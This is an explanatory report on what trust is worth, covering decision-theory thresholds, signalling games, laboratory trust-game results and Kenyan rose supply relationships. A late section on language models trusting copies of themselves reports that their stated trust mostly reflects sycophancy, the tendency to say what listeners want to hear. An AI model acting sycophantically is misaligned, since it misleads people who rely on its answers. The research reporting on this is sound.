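# What Trust Is Worth and How Rivals and Partners Invest in It

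## What trust is and how it can have a price

Trust is the willingness to depend on another party who could gain by letting you down. A bank depends on a borrower when it lends money, and a government depends on a rival when it scraps missiles before it can be certain that the rival has scrapped any. In each case, someone has to take the risk of going first. Sociologists, economists, psychologists and political scientists have studied when people take that risk and what they lose when nobody does.

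Firms and governments spend money and give up advantages to earn trust. Companies that build the most capable AI systems, and that say they would like to slow down together but doubt one another, may have reason to do the same. How much anyone should spend or give up depends on how much they would gain from the trust. In simple cases, a rough calculation can estimate this using a little decision theory (the study of choice under risk) and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose).

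### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

The party who depends on another does the trusting, and trustworthiness is the other party's actual disposition to honour that dependence. Either often exists without the other. A good swindler gets plenty of trust but deserves none, while an honest newcomer may deserve trust for years before getting any.

A shopkeeper who bolts the goods to the shelf does not have to think well of the customers to rely on them not to steal. Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994), in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, used "assurance" to mean the perception that a partner's incentives will lead it to cooperate. In practice, assurance is reliance based on checks or penalties that leave the other party no reason to cheat. The paper describes trust as a bias towards reading incomplete information about a partner favourably, which is not necessarily a mistake.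 Its questionnaire defines trust more warmly, as the "expectation of goodwill and benign intent", according to *Trust in People*, UBC Sauder's catalogue entry for the scale. That is a little narrower than willingness to depend, since someone can expect goodwill and still refuse to depend on the other person because the stakes are too high.

One old way to get assurance is to deal only within a closed circle of committed partners, which means giving up every better offer outside it. Yamagishi and Yamagishi argued that commitment becomes a liability as those outside offers improve. They assumed that such circles matter more in Japan than in the United States, derived a set of predictions, and surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents. Most of the predictions held. The Americans reported more trust in people in general, and the Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through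 personal relations. The survey recorded how people describe themselves (the Americans also rated themselves more honest and fair), not what they would risk by trusting someone. Reiersen (2017), in *Trust as a Booster*, later turned the argument into a small formal model, in which personal networks protect their members from cheats but keep them out of larger, more profitable markets, and trust in strangers lets them leave those networks.

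### Two places the value comes from

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1974 that trust is an economic good. He called it "an important lubricant of a social system" because people who can take each other's word save themselves a great deal of trouble. (He also thought that anyone who had to buy trust would already doubt what they had bought, an objection that applies most strongly to gifts and hostages.) In an earlier paper on market failure, Arrow had explained that people without trust must arrange expensive sanctions and guarantees, and that they pass up deals that would have left both sides better off.

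A story that the sociologist James Coleman used in a lecture shows how trust can have a price. As Coleman (1982) retold it in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a Norwegian shipowner rang the merchant bank Hambros in London late on a Friday afternoon. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his repaired ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend in the yard would cost him at least £20,000. The Hambros manager sent a telex to a bank in Amsterdam, and within minutes that bank had told the yard that the money was there, without anyone signing anything. A loan agreement would have protected Hambros, but lawyers could hardly have drawn one up in half an hour, and waiting until Monday would have kept the ship in the yard all weekend. Having a banker who trusted him therefore saved the shipowner roughly £20,000 or more.

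The Amsterdam bank needed to trust only Hambros, not the shipowner, because Hambros would owe the money if he defaulted. Coleman calls this kind of intermediary a guarantor. An adviser who vouches for somebody, by contrast, risks only his reputation for good judgement. If he is wrong, people stop listening to him, but he does not have to pay the £200,000.

### The trust threshold

Coleman thought the manager was deciding whether to place a bet, and that the decision should depend on three numbers: what the trusting party gains if the other side honours the trust (G), what it loses if the other side betrays it (L), and the probability of honest treatment (p). Coleman's rule is to place trust when the odds of honesty, p/(1−p), exceed L/G.

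The rule follows from the expected value of cooperating, which is the gain times its probability minus the loss times its probability:

pG − (1−p)L

The party should go ahead when this is above zero, assuming that declining brings in nothing and that the party neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake. Rearranging gives

p > L/(G+L)

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of being treated honestly at which cooperating is worth the risk.

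In a deal with G = 50 and L = 100, the threshold is 100/150, or two-thirds. A party that puts the chance of honesty at 0.5 expects 25 − 50 = −25 and declines. A party that puts it at 0.9 expects 45 − 10 = 35 and accepts. Moving from the first belief to the second is therefore worth 35, because the doubtful party would have declined and received 0. Using the full difference between −25 and 35, which is 60, would count an expected loss that the party avoids by declining.

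For the same reason, the value of trust does not rise steadily with belief. An increase in belief from 0.3 to 0.6 is large but worth nothing, because the party declines before and after. Above two-thirds, each further percentage point is worth 1.5. Someone who spends a modest sum on winning over a deeply suspicious partner may get no return until the partner's belief passes two-thirds.

The threshold also shows how much confidence ordinary commerce requires. Suppose the shipowner's future business was worth £10,000 to Hambros, though the manager could not have put an exact figure on it. With £200,000 at risk, the bank needed to be more than 95 per cent sure of repayment. The psychologist Morton Deutsch's 1962 definition of trust, as Kretschmer quotes it, says that trusting behaviour exposes a person to a penalty larger than the possible gain. In Coleman's terms, L is then bigger than G and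 the threshold is above one-half. Coleman's rule does not require L to be bigger than G, and people do place trust at worse than even odds when they have little to lose.

The 35 in the example depends on the belief being right. If the other party is honest only half the time, a partner who has come to believe 0.9 loses 25 per deal on average, and whoever talked it into that belief has harmed it. Trust is therefore valuable only when it matches trustworthiness, and misplaced trust can have a negative value. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how network marketers exploit misplaced trust. They tell recruits stories that present the costs of signing up friends and family as benefits, so that joining looks rational by Coleman's rule. A recruit can apply the rule correctly and still come out badly because the marketers supplied the numbers.

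That is why bankers pay for information. Coleman observed that people deciding whether to trust look for facts that will move their estimate well above or below the threshold. In the same example, an informant who always knows whether the other party will be honest is worth 25 at p = 0.5, because half the time the first party can now collect 50 that it would have passed up. At p = 0.9 the informant is worth 10, the expected loss avoided. The informant's value peaks at about 33 at the threshold, where trusting and not trusting have the same expected value.

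Checks also have a price, which limits how much trust can be worth. Suppose the party can pay 20 for an inspection that makes cheating impossible. It then earns 50 − 20 = 30 for certain without having to trust anybody. A belief of 0.9 is now worth only 5 more than inspecting, and perfect confidence only 20 more, which is the price of the inspection it replaces. Trust is therefore worth most where checks are slow or impossible, and nobody should pay much for it where good checks are cheap.

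### Two games

So far this section has not explained where p comes from. Judging how another party is likely to behave requires looking at what it stands to gain, and two small games cover many of the cases. The payoffs below are made up, but their order defines each game.

| What the two parties do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 each | 10 each |
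| One cooperates, the other does not | −50 for the cooperator, 60 for the cheat | 0 for the cooperator, 4 for the other |
| Neither cooperates | 0 each | 4 each |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. With these numbers, a party that cheats gets 60 instead of 10 if its partner is honest, and 0 instead of −50 if its partner cheats. Two sensible parties therefore both cheat and get nothing, when they could have had 10 each. Even a party that is certain of its partner's honesty gets more by cheating. The obstacle to cooperation is temptation, which is what a party gains immediately by cheating instead of cooperating.

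In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both hold their positions, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each hunter gets 10 from the stag or 4 from a hare, so neither gains by leaving a partner who stays. A hunter who stays gets 6 more than the hare is worth if the other stays too, and loses 4 if the other leaves. The trust threshold is therefore 4/(6+4), or 0.4, which means staying is the better choice when a hunter thinks the other is more than 40% likely to stay. Since only doubt about the other can keep the hunters from cooperating, reassurance alone can move them from hunting hares to catching the stag.

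Reassurance is worthwhile if two rivals are in a stag hunt, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma it is useless or even harmful, because a rival who believes the other's reassurance loses 50.

### How a future makes honesty pay

Most partners meet more than once, and repetition can turn the first game into something close to the second. How close it gets depends on the discount factor, the weight a party gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 values 10 next round as much as 9 today, and 10 in the round after that as much as 8.1. The factor can represent impatience or the chance that the dealings will continue. A perfectly patient firm that sees a one-in-ten risk of the relationship ending each round should also use 0.9.

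Let cooperation pay 10 a round for as long as it lasts, and let cheating pay 60 once and nothing after, because the partner walks away for good. The stream from honesty adds up to 10/(1−δ), with δ (delta) as the discount factor. For a patient party with δ = 0.9 this is 10/0.1 = 100. That beats 60, and the party stays honest. For an impatient party with δ = 0.8 it is 10/0.2 = 50, and the party takes the 60. The dividing line is five-sixths, or about 0.83, where the two come out equal. In general, honesty pays when

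10/(1−δ) > 60

or, in words, when the future relationship is worth more than the temptation. An agreement that both sides keep for this reason, with no court to enforce it, is a relational contract.

The condition is easy to break. If the temptation rises to 110, the patient party cheats too. If cheating goes unnoticed, the partner has no reason to walk away. If both parties know which round will be the last, each will plan to cheat in it. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, so they will cheat in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

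Two patient parties can still fail to cooperate, because neither can see the other's discount factor. Each prefers 100 from lasting honesty to 60 from a single betrayal, so the repeated game is a stag hunt for them. A patient party that opens honestly gains 40 over cheating if its partner is also patient, and loses 50 if the partner cheats in the first round. By the threshold formula, it should open honestly only if it puts the chance of a patient partner above 50/90, or about 56 per cent. If both parties put the chance lower, they never start an agreement that both would have kept.

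This also makes trust harder to distinguish from assurance. A party that knows its partner is patient is relying on the partner's interests, which is assurance. It needs trust for what it doesn't know, mainly how much the partner cares about the future.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

The patient party can't distinguish itself by saying that it is patient, because being believed is worth 60 to the impatient party, which will say the same thing. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the same whether or not it is true.

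Cheap talk can convey information. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, traces the formal study of it to Crawford and Sobel, who showed that talk can carry more precise information the more closely the interests of speaker and listener agree. In the stag hunt, for example, a hunter who intends to chase hares gets 4 whatever the other hunter does, so he gains nothing by lying about his plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lie can be worth 60, so the listener should discount what the speaker says accordingly. Trager also reports Battaglini's finding that full disclosure is possible when more than one expert gives an opinion on several issues, but never occurs when there is only one issue.

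When talk cannot establish trust, a party can send a costly signal, an act that is worthwhile for a trustworthy party but unprofitable for an untrustworthy one. Suppose that a partner will deal only with someone who first pays a sunk cost, a sum that the payer cannot recover. The patient party would pay up to 100, since it will earn 100 by being honest. The impatient party would pay up to 60, since it would earn 60 by cheating at once. Any cost between 60 and 100 therefore separates the two types. If the cost is 80, the patient party gains 20 by paying and the impatient party would lose 20, so only the patient party pays, and the partner learns which is which.

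If the proof cost 40, both the honest party and the cheat would pay, and the partner would learn nothing. If it cost 120, neither would pay. The cost must be more than a cheat would gain from being accepted and less than an honest party would gain. The cheat's gain therefore sets the lowest price of proof, however honest the party that pays it. Here the honest party must give up at least 60 of its 100, and nobody else gets that money if it is burned, so the honest party would prefer a cheaper method.

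### Four kinds of signalling cost

Political scientists have studied this problem because it is acute for governments. A state that really would fight, or really would keep the peace, has to show that it is not bluffing. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two methods. A leader can sink costs, by paying for something like a troop mobilisation in advance, or tie hands, by creating a cost that falls due only if the leader fails to follow through. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that this distinction combines two separate questions. The signaller can incur the cost now or later, and the total may or may not depend on whether the signaller keeps its word, which makes four kinds of cost.

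**Sunk costs** are paid up front and do not depend on later conduct. A job applicant who buys her own ticket across the country for a first interview has spent the fare whether or not she would stay in the job. Spending it does not change her later choices, so it can build trust only by showing what sort of person would spend it.

A **tied hands** signal carries a penalty that comes later, and only if the signaller breaks the promise. A man who announces to his whole office that he has given up smoking will be embarrassed if he starts again. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea to the 1950s, when the economist Thomas Schelling proposed it as a way for the United States to credibly threaten war to defend its interests around the world.

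In the running example, an honest party loses less by tying its hands than by sinking costs. The impatient party gets 60 from cheating and 50 from honesty, so any penalty above 10 is enough to keep it honest, provided someone will reliably impose it. A party that keeps its promise never incurs the penalty, whereas proof by sunk cost took more than 60. In Fearon's model of threats and crises, leaders also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, though tying their hands brings a greater risk of war. The penalty Fearon had in mind was the political damage leaders suffer at home for backing down, but Quek cites a study by Trachtenberg of a dozen great-power crises that found little evidence of that mechanism.

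**Instalment costs** are costs the signaller will have to pay later, whatever they do. Someone who signs a year's lease in a new partner's city will owe rent each month even if the relationship ends. Quek gives the larger example of an American nuclear base in an allied country. The specialised infrastructure for nuclear weapons at existing local airbases cost $384 million in total, which is a sunk cost. He estimates that the instalment cost of maintaining one such base is about $260 million a year.

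Instalments can fail to separate a patient party from an impatient one. Suppose the signaller in the example commits to paying a fixed sum every round, starting now. The patient party values the whole stream at ten times the sum and can bear anything under 10 a round. The impatient party discounts future bills just as it discounts future gains, so it values the same stream at only five times the sum and will not be deterred by anything under 12 a round. Any instalment large enough to deter the impatient party is therefore too large for the patient one. Instalments would work as well as a lump sum if the parties differed in conscience and not in patience. Quek adds that some signallers can stop paying, in which case the instalments must be backed by tied hands.

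**Reducible costs** arise immediately, but the signaller can offset them later by keeping its word. Quek gives the example of a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. Packing was a nuisance, but leaving would have required it anyway, so leaving is now easier and the threat more believable. An undergraduate who takes graduate courses similarly shows that she is serious about a doctorate. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced that he had evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which did little to help the United States win a war but reduced what it stood to lose in one. A deposit that is returned for good behaviour is a peaceful example.

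Real signals tend to mix these kinds of cost. Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands, and that scholars who looked only at the sunk part dismissed mobilisation as a signal too quickly. The nuclear base costs money to build and more money to run. We learn rather little from a single figure for what somebody spent on a promise unless we also know how much of it they would get back by keeping the promise and how much more they would owe by breaking it.

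Quek tested whether people respond to these costs as the theory expects. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read a short scenario in which Country X threatens war over territory and backs the threat with one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than no cost, while a cost of 10 was much more convincing. This is roughly what the separating condition predicts, because a cost that a bluffer could also bear should persuade nobody. Reducible costs, however, raised credibility even at 2. The respondents had nothing at stake and were judging imaginary countries. They were also judging a threat, whereas this report is mostly about promises. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people played such a dispute as a game. Determined players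 were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way just as often without the signal as with it.

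## The trust game: what people stake on strangers in the laboratory

In economists' standard trust experiment, people stake money on a stranger. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) designed the game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Two strangers play once, with no contract, no reputation to protect and no means of punishing each other.

Two players sit in different rooms with ten $1 bills each. The first mover decides how many of the ten to send to the second. The experimenter triples the transfer, so $5 arrives as $15. The second mover then returns any amount of the tripled money, including none, and the game ends. Neither player learns who the other was, and the experimenter never learns who made which choice.

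A second mover who cares only about money keeps everything. A first mover who expects this sends nothing, and each goes home with $10. If the first mover had sent all $10, the pair would have had $40 to share. As with the shipowner's loan, there is a gain only if someone goes first, and that person has to rely on the other to decide how to divide it.

Only 2 of the 32 first movers sent nothing, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online handbook summary of the experiment. Five sent the full $10, and the average was $5.16. The replies were much more divided. Of the 28 second movers whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and 12 returned more than their partners had sent.

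Second movers returned $4.66 on average, so the average first mover lost 50 cents. But the average pair left with $30.32 instead of $20, of which the first mover had $9.50 and the second $20.82. Trust was worth about $10 to the pair, and the second mover, who had taken no risk, got all of that plus the 50 cents the first mover lost.

Berg and colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs, who first read a summary of what the earlier players had done. The summary showed how many people had kept the money, but first movers still sent an average of $5.36, about the same as before, and got back $6.46. Those who sent all $10 received $13.17 on average, up from $10.20. The difference in paybacks between the two groups was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so this is weak evidence that knowing how others had behaved made second movers more generous.

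### Does trusting pay?

Thirty-two pairs of Minnesota undergraduates are too few to settle whether trusting strangers is profitable. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, quote the pooled averages for 84 experiments as 50 per cent of the endowment sent and 37 per cent of the available money returned.

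When the experimenter triples the transfer, the first mover breaks even if a third of the tripled sum comes back. At 37 per cent, each dollar sent would bring back $1.11. I would not put much weight on that 11 per cent profit, because some experiments used a different multiplier, and we cannot tell from an average share whether the people who sent the most also got the best shares. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) reports that first movers lost money on average in the original experiment and in many later ones. Trusting a stranger in this game probably comes close to breaking even, which is a poor reward for the risk.

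The percentage returned also depends on which money is counted. Kovacs and colleagues ran the game online with 7,236 people, in samples representative of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. First movers sent 60 per cent of their endowment, and second movers returned 34 per cent of what they had available, which included their own endowment of 10. A first mover who sends 6 leaves the partner with 28 and needs only 21 per cent of that back to break even.

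Details of the procedure also affect the results. *Trust games* reports lower transfers when payment is random, when the partner is simulated, and in experiments run in Africa. Second movers return less if they are students or if they play both roles. Hiding people's choices from the experimenter has no significant effect, which eases the concern that players are generous only because the experimenter is watching.

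### Trust or generosity

Someone who sends $5 to a stranger might be trusting the stranger to return some of it, or might simply like the idea of a stranger getting $15. The original game cannot separate these motives, so Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, added two games to distinguish them.

Cox compared the full game with two other versions. In one, the second mover could not return anything, so whatever the first mover sent was a gift. In the other, the first mover made no decision. Cox gave each pair the same amounts that a pair in the full game had held after the transfer, and let the second mover hand some over. Anything the second mover gave up could not be repayment for a kindness, since the first mover had done nothing.

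| Game | Pairs | Average sent | Average returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust game | 32 | $5.97 | $4.94 |
| Second mover cannot return anything | 30 | $3.63 | none possible |
| First mover makes no choice | 32 | none sent | $2.06 |

First movers sent $5.97 on average in the full game, where the partner could repay them, and $3.63 when the money was a pure gift. The difference was most visible among people who sent all $10, who numbered 13 of 32 in the full game and 4 of 30 in the gift version. First movers would apparently have given away 61 per cent of the $5.97 with no prospect of return. Because people who don't mind whether the money comes back are not depending on anybody, only the remaining $2.34, or 39 per cent, reflects trust. Counting the whole $5.97 would overstate trust about two and a half times.

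By the same subtraction, $2.88 of the $4.94 that second movers returned was repayment for having been trusted. This second result is less certain. One of Cox's three tests detected no difference in the distribution of amounts returned. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated the experiment with workers from an online job market and found evidence of trust but not of repayment for it. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, found the same with American participants recruited online. People outside the university laboratory seem to trust strangers a little, but it is much less clear that they treat a stranger better for having trusted them.

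In the large international sample, generosity also seemed to matter more than calculation. Kovacs and colleagues had the same people divide 10 units of money with a stranger who could do nothing in return. The amount they gave away was the best predictor of what they sent in the trust game, accounting for 13 per cent of the variation. The return they expected and their tolerance for risk also mattered, but less.

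### The extra cost of being cheated

Cox's subtraction could also miss some trust. A referee pointed out that someone might happily give $5 to a person who cannot return it, yet be angry if a person who could return it kept it. Expecting that anger, he might hold back some money in the full game. Cox replied that this would make the test conservative, since anyone who still sent more in the full game must have had enough confidence in the partner to overcome the fear.

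Economists call this dislike betrayal aversion, and it raises the trust threshold. In the earlier example, with 50 to gain and 100 to lose, the threshold was two-thirds. If being cheated also feels as bad as losing another 50, the threshold rises to 150/200, or three-quarters. If the same loss of 100 came from bad luck, the threshold would still be two-thirds. This person must therefore be about eight percentage points more confident of a good outcome when the risk is that someone might cheat him.

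Researchers dispute how common such people are. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025) write in *Heuristic Trust* that a betrayal after a promise hurts more than a plain failure to reciprocate, but they also cite a sceptical treatment of betrayal aversion by Fetchenhauer and colleagues. They add that people judging a partner tend to focus on their own possible gains and losses and neglect the partner's temptation to cheat.

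### Promises and displays of generosity

The standard game does not let players talk. One variation does, though in theory a promise made in it should be worth almost nothing. The first mover can stay out, in which case both players get $5. If she goes in, the second mover can either take $14 and leave her with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die for her. She gets $12 on any number except 1, and nothing on a 1. Before she decides, he may write her a message, as long as it doesn't identify him.

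If he rolls, she gets $10 on average, a gain of $5 from going in. If he doesn't, she loses $5. So she should go in if she thinks he is more than 50 per cent likely to roll. He can write "I promise to roll" at no cost and then take the extra $4. She would not know that he had cheated, since the die could have come up 1. The message is cheap talk, and selfish players should ignore it.

In practice, though, promises tend to increase cooperation, as Krueger and colleagues note, citing experiments going back to the 1980s. The most likely reason is that many people dislike breaking their word. If the second mover would give up more than $4 to avoid lying, he will keep his promise, but the first mover can't see how much lying bothers him and has to guess. She also has reason to trust the promise less as the stakes rise, since someone who keeps his word when $4 is at stake may break it for $4,000.

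A generous gift might convey more than a promise because it costs money, but in a trust game played once, a cheat can afford a bigger gift than an honest player. Suppose that a second mover can make a public gift before the first mover decides whether to send $5. An honest second mover, who means to split the resulting $15 evenly, gains $7.50 from being trusted, while a cheat gains the full $15. The theory of costly signals requires the reverse, that honest players gain more from being trusted than cheats do. Repeated play could make honesty worth more than cheating, but a single game has no later rounds.

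A gift can still separate honest players from dishonest ones if giving is less of a sacrifice for the honest player because he gets some satisfaction from it. The evidence for that is moderately good. Kovacs and colleagues found that the amount people gave to a passive stranger explained about 10 per cent of the variation in what they returned as second movers, more than any other factor. Generous people are therefore somewhat more trustworthy on average, but the link is weak enough that many generous people could keep the money and many stingy ones could return it. Those gifts were also anonymous. Once people know that a potential partner is watching, some will give because they expect to profit from it, and a gift of any given size becomes less informative.

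### Starting small

Partners who will meet again can learn about each other with less risk by starting with small stakes. Roberts and Sherratt in 1998 and Watson in 1999 developed theories of relationships that grow this way. The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 10 a round for cooperating, 60 for cheating and a loss of 50 for being cheated, shows why starting small works and how it can go wrong.

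If the parties play the first round at a tenth of those stakes, a cheat takes only 6 and the victim loses only 5, then leaves knowing that the partner cheats. However, a clever cheat will behave well until the stakes are worth stealing. If the stakes jump to full size in the second round, a cheat with a discount factor of 0.5 can take 6 now, or wait and get 1 now and 60 next round, which together are worth 31 today. The cheat will therefore wait, so good behavior in the first round doesn't show that a partner is honest.

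Now let the stakes grow by half each round. Waiting pays 1 today and 9 next round, for a total of 5.5, which is less than 6. The cheat does better by striking immediately, when it can do the least damage. If the stakes grow by a factor g each round, this cheat strikes at once whenever

60 > 10 + 0.5 × 60g

which holds for any g below five-thirds. Small first stakes therefore expose cheats only if the later stakes rise slowly enough. How slowly depends on the cheat's patience. For the impatient party of the previous section, whose discount factor was 0.8, the limit on g is about 1.04, and the stakes could grow by only 4 per cent a round.

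Honest partners earn less by starting small, but they need far less trust to begin. Suppose two patient parties with a discount factor of 0.9 start at a tenth of full stakes and raise them by half each round. They reach full stakes in the seventh round, by which time they have given up about 32 of the 100 they would have earned by starting at full stakes. Opening honestly at full stakes makes sense only if a party puts the chance of a patient partner above 56 per cent. With the small start, opening honestly is worth about 62 more than cheating if the partner is patient and loses 5 if the partner cheats. The chance then needs to be only above 8 per cent, so even two parties who are quite suspicious of each other can begin.

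Krueger and colleagues make a related argument for trusting in order to learn. Someone who never trusts anybody can stay wrongly suspicious indefinitely, because he never finds out that he was wrong. Taking small risks would correct him whether he expected too little of people or too much.

For the one-shot game they give the opposite advice, which is to send everything or nothing. They cite a finding by Pillutla and colleagues that second movers give first movers a profit only when the first movers have sent everything. A partial transfer may look like distrust, and without a second round it cannot serve as a test. But the original experiment does not fit this advice very well. First movers who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, a higher rate of return than the $10.20 average for those who sent $10. I would not conclude from this that caution offends people. In a continuing relationship,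 a small opening stake also has a purpose the other side can understand, because there is a next round.

### When controls replace goodwill

Instead of taking a risk, the first mover might insist on a control, such as a minimum that the partner must return. But partners who would have repaid trust may then return only the minimum. Cox's experiment didn't test such rules, but it gives a rough idea of how much could be lost. Second movers returned $4.94 on average when the first mover had chosen to trust them and $2.06 when the first mover had made no choice. If a control removed the sense of having been trusted, the average return could fall by as much as $2.88.

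Whether a control is worth the lost goodwill depends on how much it secures. The average transfer in Cox's full game became $17.91 after tripling. A rule that guaranteed the first mover a dollar or two of this might lose more in goodwill than it brought in. A rule that guaranteed an even split would secure nearly $9, enough to be worthwhile even if all the goodwill disappeared. Weak controls are the ones to avoid, because they annoy people without binding them to much. Controls are also unlikely to do this kind of harm where there is no extra goodwill to lose, as appears to be the case among the online participants of Drucker and of Mayo. These conclusions are inferred from games without controls, and people may react more strongly to an insulting rule than to a partner who never had a choice.

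Even if nobody resents a control, it can also prevent a party from learning whether its partner is honest. When the rules make cheating impossible, honest and dishonest partners behave alike, so a year of perfect performance is no evidence of what either would do without those rules. A party that initially put the chance of an honest partner at one-half would have no reason to change that estimate. Controls that leave some room for cheating avoid this problem, and trust can grow alongside them. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) circulated earlier versions of their experiments in this area under the title "The Complementary Nature of Trust and Contract Enforcement", which refers to the more hopeful possibility that trust and enforcement make each other work better.

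### Language models that trust one another

Developers increasingly use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as agents that work together, and researchers have begun testing these agents in the same games. Earlier studies found that models' choices in trust games and loan decisions were broadly similar to people's. In the 2026 conference paper *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues examined whether different signs of trust are consistent with each other.

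The experimenters tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which were well behind the models in use by late 2026, and always paired a model with a copy of itself. They tried 24 ways of building trust. In some, the two copies made small talk for three turns, or the experimenters pasted in a friendly conversation they had written. In others, the experimenters used background instructions to tell the trusting copy that it already had a relationship with its partner, sometimes adding small talk.

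After each treatment the experimenters measured trust in three ways. They gave the model an 18-question scale that psychologists use for couples, with items about dependability, faith and predictability. They ran 36 variations on investment games, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. They also had the partner argue against the model's usual answer to a question, and recorded whether the answer changed. The questions included 434 contentious yes-or-no items and 1,225 comparisons between politicians. For each model and question, the argument was identical under every treatment, so a higher rate of persuasion had to come from the relationship.

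In the 2025 preprint, Buyl and colleagues report the share of the budget that each of three models invested before any trust-building. As the imaginary sum rose from $10 to $100,000, the first model's share fell from 79 to 71 per cent and the second's from 58 to 33 per cent, while the third's stayed at 75 per cent.

All the kinds of treatment made the models easier to persuade. But the treatments that most raised the faith models stated on the questionnaire tended to increase investment at $1,000 the least, with a rank correlation of −0.54 (where −1 means exactly opposite orderings). Most of the correlations between stated trust and the other measures were much closer to zero. In one treatment, the instructions described the partner as a trusted confidant and the copies also made small talk. Stated faith rose by 12 percentage points and persuasion on the yes-or-no questions by 18, but investment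 at $100,000 fell by 13. The same instructions without the small talk raised that investment by 12.

Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire mostly picks up social cues and sycophancy, the tendency of language models to say what the listener wants to hear. That seems plausible, since the partner itself asked the questions ("Have you found that I am thoroughly dependable?"). The investments have weaknesses too. No money changed hands, the models had no memory beyond a single conversation, and a model playing with a copy of itself is not dealing with a typical stranger.

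People's stated trust matches their behavior somewhat better than the models' does. In Kovacs and colleagues' six-country sample, those who said that most people can be trusted also sent significantly more in the game. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Kovacs and colleagues compared individuals, while Buyl and colleagues compared treatments averaged over three models. Still, asking an agent how much it trusts another will tell an engineer little about whether it would give the other agent the password to a company's accounts. A trial with a fake password would be more informative, if the agent has as much apparent reason for caution as it would with the real one.

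## Suppliers and buyers: Kenyan roses and car parts

Some firms that trade with each other for years leave records that show what the relationship was worth, and those of Kenya's rose exporters are unusually good. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, combined four years of customs records with auction prices and a survey of growers. They used an outbreak of violence to find out which customers the growers would make sacrifices for.

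A Kenyan grower can export its roses through the Dutch flower auctions, where the auction house inspects them, sells them and pays the grower at once. It can also sell directly to a foreign buyer, usually a wholesaler, at a price the two fix at the start of the season. Direct sales cost less in freight and give the grower steady orders, but courts can do little to enforce the agreements. The buyer can refuse to pay and claim that the roses arrived in bad condition, the grower can say they were fine, and the roses will wilt before anyone can settle the dispute. Of the 74 growers in the survey, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer. Fewer than a third of those contracts covered volumes, quality or delivery dates.

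### A lower bound on the value of a relationship

Auction prices rise sharply around Valentine's Day, while prices in direct sales hardly move. A grower who has promised roses at 12 cents may therefore be tempted to sell them at auction for 20 cents. The buyer may also be tempted to take the roses and not pay. If both keep their word only because they want future business, that business must be worth at least as much as they could have gained by cheating.

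Let Q be the number of roses due that week, C the contract price and A the auction price. The grower keeps its promise if

value of the relationship to the grower ≥ (A − C) × Q

and the buyer pays if

value of the relationship to the buyer ≥ C × Q

Adding the two gives

total value of the relationship ≥ A × Q

"Value" here means the gain a party expects from future dealings, discounted to today, beyond that from its next best alternative. The contract price cancels out of the total, so the researcher needs only the auction price and the number of roses shipped.

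The figures below are invented, though the contract price and the ordinary week's volume are close to the averages in the data.

| Valentine's week | |
|---|---|
| Roses due (Q) | 200,000 |
| Contract price (C) | €0.12 |
| Auction price (A) | €0.20 |
| Grower's gain from selling at auction instead | €16,000 |
| Buyer's gain from not paying | €24,000 |
| Least the relationship can be worth | €40,000 |

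If the same pair trades 100,000 roses in an ordinary week, for €12,000, the relationship is worth at least 3.3 weeks' sales.

Macchiavello and Morjaria did this calculation for relationships that had produced at least 20 shipments in the 20 weeks before the violence. There were 189 of them, between 56 exporters and 71 buyers. For each one they found the week of the season in which the roses would have fetched the most at auction, which was Valentine's week in about 40 per cent of cases. In the season before the violence, the average relationship was worth at least 384 per cent of its average weekly revenue, or nearly four weeks' sales. The buyer's side was worth at least 270 per cent and the grower's at least 161 per cent. (These add up to more than the total, most likely because the grower's value counts as zero where the buyer paid more than the auction price.)

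Four weeks' sales is about 7 per cent of a year's. Where new firms can enter freely, they will spend their expected profits on starting relationships, so the estimate is also a minimum for the cost of starting one. The true cost may be several times higher. Macchiavello and Morjaria cite a study of Colombian chemical firms in which starting to export cost between 18 and 42 per cent of export revenue. Their own estimate is low partly because it assumes that a cheat gets away with only one week's roses.

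In one respect, though, the figure could be too high, because the method attributes all restraint by growers and buyers to the value of a single relationship. A grower who keeps promises out of conscience would resist the auction price even if the relationship were worth little. A buyer who refuses to pay might also lose other suppliers, since Kenyan growers work close together and can warn one another.

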